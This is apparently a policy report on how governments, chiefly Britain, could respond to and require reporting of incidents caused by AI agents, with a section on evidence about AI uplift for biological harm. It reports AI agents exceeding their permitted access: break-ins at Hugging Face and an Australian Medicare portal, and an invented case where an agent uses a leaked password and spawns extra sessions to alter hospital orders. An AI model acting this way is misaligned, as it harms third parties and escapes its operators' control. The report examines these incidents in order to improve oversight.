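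Some victims will be hard to reach, as one of Anthropic's three was. An unexpected email about a rogue AI agent can look like a scam, and a small company may have nobody assigned to read it. A phone call from a known government number would probably work better. The victim may also be an individual with no security department, like the maintainer in AISI's case.

### Deciding whether a model may return to use

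The developer currently decides when to restart a model. Before doing so, it should have an explanation of what went wrong, test results for the fix, and a plan for detecting the behaviour if it returns. OpenAI had no such explanation when it restarted its hacking test on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A cautious developer would bring the model back in stages, perhaps starting with a few users and no internet access, then restoring one permission at a time. The NSA and its partners recommended the same gradual approach for organisations first adopting agents. The developer should also write down beforehand what would make it stop again, because the argument for carrying on looks stronger once customers are using the product.

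The government has not said what part the unit would play in this decision, which is one of the largest gaps in its announcements. Even without legal power, the unit could inspect the evidence and publish an opinion, and a company would probably hesitate to relaunch a model against its public advice. A veto would be stronger, but it would make the unit partly responsible for any later failure and might tempt it to refuse every request. Narayan has urged companies not to release systems whose risks they can't control, but that was not an order.

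### Publishing the findings

Other companies need a short warning within days and an explanation within months, and the unit should publish them separately. The warning would list signs to look for and settings to change. The explanation would describe the cause, the decisions people made and the remedies that worked.

The head of the unit would decide what to leave out of the published report. The unit may have good reason to withhold details such as the victim's identity, a weakness that hasn't been fixed, or information that would help someone repeat the attack. It shouldn't withhold something just because it would embarrass a company, though the company may claim that it is commercially confidential. The unit should let the companies correct errors in a draft. It should also show readers where it has removed text, as METR's account of the Hugging Face attack did.

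AISI published its account ten days after its agents first misbehaved, compared with a median of 70 days in Manifold Security's count, but publishing quickly is easier when an organisation is writing about its own exercise. A report is only useful if somebody follows it up, so the unit should list its recommendations, name the organisation each one concerns, and report a year later on what happened.

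### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

The following incident is invented. It involves an ordinary commercial agent, and the responders have no special legal powers.

| Time since the first alert | What happens | What the responders decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours, at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | A medicines wholesaler sees someone changing hospital delivery orders | The wholesaler locks the account, keeps its logs and calls the NCSC |
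| 1 hour | The changes resume from another account, with each blocked attempt followed by a new one within seconds | The NCSC suspects an agent, calls in the agent unit and rates the incident as serious because patients could suffer |
| 2 hours | The traffic leads to a rented cloud machine | The cloud provider won't name its customer, but it agrees to telephone them and preserve the machine |
| 3 hours | The customer is a haulage company that had told an agent to clear a backlog of late deliveries | Its on-call engineer stops the agent |
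| 4 hours | Orders are still changing | The unit asks the model's developer to search for other activity under the company's access keys |
| 6 hours | The developer finds two more sessions that the agent had started | It suspends the company's keys, and the changes stop |
| 9 hours | The wholesaler counts 212 altered orders | NHS staff check stocks, and four hospitals get emergency deliveries |
| 24 hours | Logs show that the agent had found an old password in a shared folder and used it | The unit warns other haulage companies, and the agent stays off |

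Two weeks later, the unit and the developer rerun the task 40 times in a simulation. The agent uses the password in six runs, or 15%. The developer changes the model's instructions, and in 40 new runs the agent never uses the password. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. The unit asks for 300 runs, which would lower that limit to 1% if the agent never used the password, and advises the company to delete old passwords from shared folders whatever the result.

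The most dangerous point is the third hour, when the engineer has stopped the agent and everyone is tempted to close the case. If the responders had closed it then, the remaining sessions would have kept changing orders until someone at the wholesaler or a hospital noticed. If the haulage company had been running an open model on its own machines, the developer could not have found those sessions. The responders would have had to search the company's records instead, on a weekend, with whichever staff they could reach.

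The response depended on a cloud provider that agreed to make a call at four in the morning and an engineer with the authority to act. Nobody needed to switch the model off for the whole country. In August, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens". Such a plan has to set out arrangements like these beforehand.

### A team in a cyber agency, or an accident investigator?

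The government could build the unit as an operational team inside the NCSC. The team could use the NCSC's staffed control room, secure communications and working relationships with the police, cloud providers and foreign agencies. It could start work soon, and its members could stay in practice by helping with ordinary cyber attacks between incidents involving AI agents. In the hypothetical case above, nearly everything useful happened in the first six hours, and only a team like this could have taken part.

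The NCSC would be weaker at investigating incidents afterwards and publishing the lessons. It belongs to an intelligence agency and persuades victims to call partly by keeping what they say confidential, so it would be reluctant to publish a critical report about one of them. It also needs the goodwill of AI developers, whose help it relied on during the PHP emergency. If the responders made a mistake, they would be investigating their own work.

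An independent investigator would find it easier to publish unwelcome findings. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but ministers don't direct its conclusions. It investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, which encourages pilots and engineers to be candid. Its inspectors can enter premises and collect evidence without an invitation. It can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but recipients must reply. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

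The comparison with aviation has limits. AI agents have no standard equivalent of a flight recorder, and an agent, unlike a crashed aircraft, may still be running when investigators arrive. Britain may also have too few serious AI incidents to keep a full-time board busy.

American experience suggests that independence also needs protection in law. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on its transport accident board. In 2024 the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to officials' email, which showed that such a body can criticise a powerful company. But the board could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

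The best arrangement would probably use both models, as aviation does when fire crews put out the fire and separate investigators establish why the engine failed. The NCSC could host the responders, and AISI could lend some of its hundred or so technical experts. A small investigating body with its own legal standing could take over the few incidents that deserved a full inquiry. It could hire staff from organisations such as METR for each case and would cost little between cases. The Budget's wording gives both jobs to one unit. If ministers keep it that way, they should at least assign different people to investigate, and the responders should preserve the evidence from the first hour so that someone unfamiliar with the incident could examine it.

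## Who must report an AI incident, and what if the developer is abroad?

By early December 2026, the EU and California required the largest AI developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York was about to do the same. The UK had no such requirement, although a bill in its last stages would let ministers gather information after an AI agent got out of control. None of these rules required a developer to tell a foreign government that one of its agents had broken into that government's computers.

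A response unit depends on reports to learn about AI incidents. A ransomware victim at least receives a ransom demand, but the victim of an AI agent may notice nothing, as happened with two victims of Anthropic's agents. The operator may then hold the only useful evidence, and if it doesn't look for that evidence or doesn't report what it finds, the unit can't respond, however skilled it is.

Patchy reporting also makes a developer that never searches its records for incidents look safer than one that does. A duty to report doesn't fix this unless the law also requires developers to search.

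### The rules so far

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

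California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The closest federal equivalent, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require operators such as hospitals and pipeline companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, whatever the cause. The practices for AI agents that federal agencies issued in October are voluntary.

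| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | As Article 55, divided by type of harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As Article 55 | None of its own | August 2025, for companies that signed |
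| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law, caused by a high-risk system | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authority where the incident happened | Set by each country | With the high-risk rules, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from a stolen or altered model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority for the 24-hour reports | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
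| New York, RAISE Act | Largely California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for later violations | January 2027 |
| US federal, CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at an operator of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Significant incident at a regulated service | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | The regulator and the NCSC | £17m or 4% of worldwide turnover | Not yet law |

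These deadlines run from when the organisation finds out about the incident or concludes that one has happened, so a developer with poor monitoring gets longer to report than one with good monitoring. The American fines are also small for the companies concerned. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which equals about 45 minutes of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. A fine of that size wouldn't worry the company, though the bad publicity might. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be much harder to ignore.

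The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's law may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody died or was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether its agents' behaviour met these conditions.

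The European code fits the case better because it names cyber attacks. But the AI Act mostly covers models that a company has put on the European market, and most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. California's SB 53 is better on this point because it also covers models that a developer uses only internally. A law written for agent incidents would combine the two and require a report whenever a developer's agent gets into somebody else's system without permission, whether or not the model is on sale.

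### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

The damage seems to have been slight. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* quotes the British AI minister as saying the Australian government had given assurances that nobody was known to have accessed personal medical records and that there was no evidence of a wider compromise. He was still worried, and thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's defences would be breached.

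If OpenAI found out on 1 August, detection took 44 days and telling the government took another 40. If it found out on 31 August, detection took 74 days and telling the government took 10. Either way, detection accounts for more than half of the delay, and even a law requiring instant notification would have saved at most 40 days.

Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, used the case to argue in Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies can also monitor their agents in real time. Manifold sells such monitoring, but the dates support his argument.

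The delay after August is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew about the incident while the Australians were still unaware of it. The European code's five-day limit would have expired before 10 September even if OpenAI had found out on 31 August. But reports under the code go to Brussels, and the code doesn't guarantee that the Australian government would have heard.

A California report would have been due by 10 September only if OpenAI had found out about the break-in by 26 August. The break-in probably wasn't reportable there anyway, for the same reason as the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments.

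Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. Such a rule doesn't help when the victim doesn't know about the incident, as the Australian government apparently didn't.

The simplest remedy would be to require the developer to tell the victim directly and send a copy to the victim's national cyber agency. OpenAI didn't need a foreign regulator's help to work out whose website its agent had entered. None of the rules in the table requires developers to notify victims directly. The UK bill comes closest, as it would make data centres and some IT companies notify customers whom an incident has probably harmed. But that duty wouldn't cover a victim like the Australian government, which had not hired the agent that entered its portal.

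### The UK's bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 rules on the cyber security of essential services. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons first passed it on 16 June 2026, two days before the Medicare break-in, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill was therefore in the Lords by the time of the summer's incidents.

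On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that ministers were considering changes to the bill's regime to deal with loss of control and near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled an amendment a week later. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

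A regulated organisation would send the regulator and the NCSC a short notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an ordinary cyber incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. If the National Agentic Security Unit sits inside the NCSC, its staff could read these reports at once, whereas a unit elsewhere would need someone to forward them.

The provisions on AI are vaguer. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the October amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. That fits the limited power to gather information that Jack Miller of HelmGuard described. Elle Smith reads much more into the clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it gives ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies,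 test their products, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse.

These accounts are compatible if the clause mainly allows ministers to write detailed rules later. That would also explain why nobody has quoted a deadline or a fine that applies specifically to AI. Until those rules exist, a developer can't know what it would have to report.

Ministers also seem unsure what the clause would capture. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister replied that he might have to write to her, as Miller recounts. One possible example is a hospital's scheduling agent that changes staff permissions and locks the booking clerks out. Miller's deeper objection is that the clause depends on a "loss of oversight or control", and a company can't lose oversight it never had. If the hospital had never monitored its agent, its lawyers could argue that the clause didn't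 apply, so the least careful organisations would have the best defence.

Smith complains that the government introduced such a wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. Her complaint about the text is fair, but the subject was not new to Parliament. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that in February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should say whether a machine learning system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm. According to written evidence that UK Parliament published for the same committee, existing frameworks for managing incidents don't adequately capture how these systems fail. Had ministers taken up the idea then, they would have had eight more months to work out the details.

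Peers wanted the bill to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI and a proposal from Lord Birt for a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Lord Birt thought the bill too narrow because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, but the government was resisting a single regulator. The narrow scope is especially relevant to AI agents, since developing AI wouldn't by itself bring a company under the ordinary reporting duties. The bill also leaves out central government departments, which have their own cyber plan, so it probably wouldn't cover a British department whose website had the same kind of break-in as the Medicare portal.

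### When the model runs on foreign servers

If an agent running in Texas attacks a British hospital, the NCSC can help the hospital block it, but nobody in Britain can turn it off. Britain's other powers over the company depend on what the company has in Britain, such as customers, staff, bank accounts or data centres.

The EU uses access to its market to reach developers abroad. The AI Act applies to a developer that sells there, wherever it is based, and foreign developers of general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can question. Companies have a reason to answer because fines depend on their worldwide turnover. The approach is much weaker against a small research company that sells nothing in Europe.

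The British bill could work similarly through its rules on critical suppliers. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used a foreign model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. That would give Britain some authority over OpenAI or Anthropic without a separate AI law.

Smith worries that such companies would respond by offering Britain their models later or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures are weak evidence against a reporting duty. The UK had no equivalent of the AI Act, so its 7% must have had other causes. Even the four-point difference between the UK and the EU can't be attributed to reporting alone, because the EU regulates much else.

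Criminal law is of limited use when an AI agent attacks without being told to. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers attacks from abroad on computers in the UK, but prosecutors have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Since 2022 an agreement with the United States has let British authorities demand data directly from American technology companies, and Australia has had a similar agreement since 2024. Both cover only serious crime, so an investigator who believes that an agent attacked by accident would struggle to use them to obtain its logs.

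The proposed emergency powers also apply only within Britain. Computer Weekly described an amendment that would let the government shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The government would give as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the order in the High Court. This power would work on an agent running in a British data centre. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Blocking British customers from a foreign model could stop some misuse in Britain, but an agent running abroad could attack a British network without a British customer account.

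So the UK mostly depends on cooperation, and it could lose that cooperation quickly, as President Trump showed in September 2026 when he asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. Infosecurity Magazine described a wider block on testing bodies anywhere outside the United States. AISI's access to unreleased models rested on agreements with the companies, which evidently did not protect that access from a White House request.

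British officials then lobbied both the companies and the US government, including at a gathering for AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. By 12 October Narayan had told MPs that AISI was testing the latest models. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the request had been to OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it also kept its access to OpenAI's models.

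The same thing could happen to evidence after an incident. If an American model damaged a British hospital, the US government might ask the developer to keep the logs from foreign investigators on security grounds. A duty in British law would at least make the developer weigh that request against a penalty. Without that duty, the developer could refuse the investigators with little consequence.

Telecompaper reports that the British government also wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These partners include the governments most likely to be involved in the next incident. But the list leaves out Japan, South Korea, India and Israel, where Anthropic's testing supplier, Irregular, is based.

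China is also outside the list, and the United States has tried a different arrangement with it. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel may be most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If AI agents on American servers broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call might persuade them otherwise.

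Such a call requires someone in Washington to know what has happened, and no federal law requires developers to tell them. The other side must also answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader agreement. According to 10 Downing Street, he has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027, and one of his four proposed "guardrails" is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The G20 has the right members, including the US, China, the EU and Australia, but its agreements aren't legally binding, so any promise would still need national laws to enforce it.

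### Should companies have to report near misses?

HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its own agents from fetching secrets. Miller writes that under the bill, a company would report such a near miss "voluntarily, if at all".

Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* appears to contradict him. The law firm says the 2018 rules require operators of essential services to report only incidents that significantly affect the continuity of the service, while the bill also covers incidents capable of having a significant impact, which it calls near misses. The two are probably describing different events. If an intruder gets into a water company's control system and leaves without touching anything, the company would have to report it under the bill. But when an agent tries to get into a system and is blocked, there may be no "incident" to report, and HelmGuard may not be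 a regulated company.

The argument for requiring reports is that near misses are more common than disasters and can have the same causes. Even when nobody recognises a warning at the time, as happened at OpenAI in June, collected reports can show which controls fail most often.

Industry generally objects to the cost of reporting. In Infosecurity Magazine, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks praised the government's focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would make Britain less competitive. She didn't say how much reporting would cost. A large developer could afford a reporting team, while a company with 20 employees might have to take an engineer off other work.

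Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If the law had required a report for every transcript that Anthropic's scan flagged, officials would have received 2.3 million reports for each of its four intrusions. Nobody would read them, and a company could bury an embarrassing case among the rest. Swaelens is right that the result depends on whom the law covers and how it defines an incident. One workable definition would be limited to cases where an agent tried to enter somebody else's system and was stopped only by luck or by one remaining control.

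Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them. A frank account of how an agent nearly broke into a bank would help the bank's lawyers if a later attempt succeeded, and a regulator might treat it as a confession. The company's own lawyers will advise it to read the definition of an incident narrowly and write as little as possible. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but it doesn't promise that the state won't act on them.

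Aviation has dealt with this problem before. In late 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood the same kind of clearance, descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

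The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, provided there was no crime or accident and the pilot has no recent record of violations. The system now typically receives about 100,000 reports a year.

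The protection is deliberately incomplete, and an airline is still responsible for a crash that it reports to NASA. British aviation also combines confidential reports with compulsory ones. Airlines must report specified events to the regulator, normally within 72 hours, and since 1982 an independent charity has taken confidential reports of other concerns from the people involved. AI could have a similar division. Developers would have to report any actual entry into an outside system, with penalties for failing to do so, and could report failed attempts in confidence.

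This would answer much of the objection about legal exposure, but AI differs from aviation in ways that make confidential reporting harder. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, while a company may need to search millions of transcripts to find one. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Anyone in the industry would have recognised the company in an anonymous report about 1,200 agents and a hacking test. The body collecting the reports might have to hold some back until it had several similar ones, or publish only the lesson.

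The body receiving reports would also have to be one that companies didn't fear. AISI is the obvious British candidate because it understands the models and can't fine anyone. If Parliament gave it the kind of statutory powers that Lord Tarassenko's amendments concern, AISI could become a better investigator, but companies could become less willing to report their mistakes to it. The government would then need another body to receive those reports, as NASA does for aviation.

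## How far can AI help someone cause biological harm?

AI models already help untrained people a good deal with biology done on a computer. It is less clear whether they help much with hands-on laboratory work. In the only large laboratory trial so far, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices with the internet alone. But very few people in either group finished, and the models dated from mid-2025. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

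### Language models and design tools

General language models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, can explain a textbook method in ordinary language, suggest why an experiment failed and help someone plan the next attempt. The main concern is that they could help novices (people without scientific training). Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks are very rare, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply that expertise to people who have only the motive.

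Biological design tools are specialised models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. They propose new molecules or predict how a molecule will behave. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

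A novice would get little from a design tool, because somebody still has to make what the tool designs, test it and probably change it. The concern is that trained scientists, or a government that employs them, could use one to create a threat that doesn't exist in nature. Design tools can also be fairly small. The EU, California and New York apply their frontier-model rules only above a certain amount of training computation, so a tool could be powerful in biology and still fall outside them.

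The two kinds of system increasingly work together, because an AI agent built on a language model can operate specialist software. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on three computer-based tasks that need both biology and programming. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, although they did less well where the task required new reasoning. This matters most for people with some training, who could use an agent to do work that would otherwise need a specialist colleague.

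### How researchers measure uplift

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether a model can answer difficult questions | Whether a person could get the answer and use it |
| Expert review | Whether specialists find a model's answers accurate and worrying | What a novice would have asked, or found without AI |
| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with AI | Whether the plans would work |
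| Computer-task trial | Whether people solve biology problems on a screen more accurately with AI | All physical work |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete practical work more often with AI | Obtaining materials and a laboratory, and any model released since |

Models have done best on knowledge tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while novices using AI scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Part of the gap between the novices and the unaided models may be because the novices used older models, but it also suggests that users can lower a model's score, for example by asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer.

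Expert reviews are easier to arrange than trials, and their results can be alarming. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Relman's account is good evidence that the chatbot knew a lot, but without a comparison group it can't show how much further a novice would get with the chatbot than with a library.

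Planning trials compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Of the seven leading developers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported such a trial by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies since 2023, reports that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only plans, and those written with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. One or two unusually capable people could shift the average in groups that small, and nobody tried to carry out the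 plans.

The largest reported effect comes from work at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models used included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference between the two results probably has more to do with the type of task than with the models.

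### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, and the only instruction they received was in safety and a half-day course on using AI.

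The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus, but used only materials participants could handle safely. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

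Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A contaminated sample or a bad week could change one person's result, and if one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead, with 6.5% against 5.3%.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting point.

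The headline result therefore supports neither the claim that AI gives novices no help nor the claim that it gives them a lot. But few novices succeeded even with AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would finish, and only four did. With so few successes, the true rate under these conditions was probably no higher than about 13%. So the models of mid-2025 did not make a large share of novices competent at producing viruses in eight weeks.

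Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks to look for smaller effects. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as in the earlier interval by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The estimate is also for a single task, and someone trying to make a virus has to complete all of them.

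The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend that is not statistically significant, which seems fair.

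### Was the problem clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, is important. The participants' own opinions gave this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants with AI also lost confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

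But the models also gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, 2026) re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks to see how people chose which materials to use and how to combine them, a part of the DNA task done at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for several extra ones and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made both choices correctly by their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

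The success rate was 41% (12 of 29) among the novices who chose correctly, compared with 21% (12 of 56) among all of them. The lower figure suggests that the practical work was the main obstacle, while the higher one suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. The higher figure may slightly overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly were perhaps also better at laboratory work. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case that practical skill alone explains the low completion rate. It is also consistent with the trial's odd finding that the AI group completed this task less often than the internet group.

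Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but they tested the advice without giving it to a new group of novices. Novices who get correct advice on one step may still fail at a later one.

The trial may have overstated or understated how much AI would help a real attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, set the tasks separately and didn't require anyone to work in secret. But participants could use AI only during the sessions, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded a picture. A determined person could spend longer on the work and learn to use the models better. One of the trial's organisers wrote in an account published by METR (2026) that nobody yet knows in which direction such trials err.

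### The developers' own ratings

In July 2025, while the trial was still running, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk. The agent can browse the web and use software for its owner. Fortune (2025) explained that "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and described the rating as precautionary. The following month, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, with the same caveat.

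Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. CB-2 is much harder to reach, because a model would have to replace the judgement of rare specialists instead of explaining published work. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A month earlier, Anthropic had also decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It expected its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this too.

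These ratings are more compatible with the laboratory trial than they seem, because the two start from different assumptions. Researchers running a trial assume that AI has no effect until the data show one. In its precautionary rating, OpenAI assumed that its model might be dangerous because it couldn't show that it was safe. When the evidence is as limited as four successes against five, a scientist can rightly report no significant effect while a company rightly applies its strictest safeguards. A "High" rating is therefore not proof that a chatbot can teach a novice to make a weapon.

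Companies also largely rate their own models. Each company writes its own thresholds, designs or commissions most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed. A developer that rates its model's risk too low avoids paying for safeguards and avoids complaints from biologists whose harmless questions those safeguards would block. It could also gain from rating the risk too high, since a high rating makes the model sound capable.

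Outside groups have provided some checks. Anthropic had CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examine Claude Opus 4.5 for biological dangers, and AISI tests models for biological misuse in the UK. In September 2026 the group MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and pointed out that the finding relied heavily on tests run by people. MCNAIR had to work from what Anthropic had published, so it assessed the company's account without repeating the tests.

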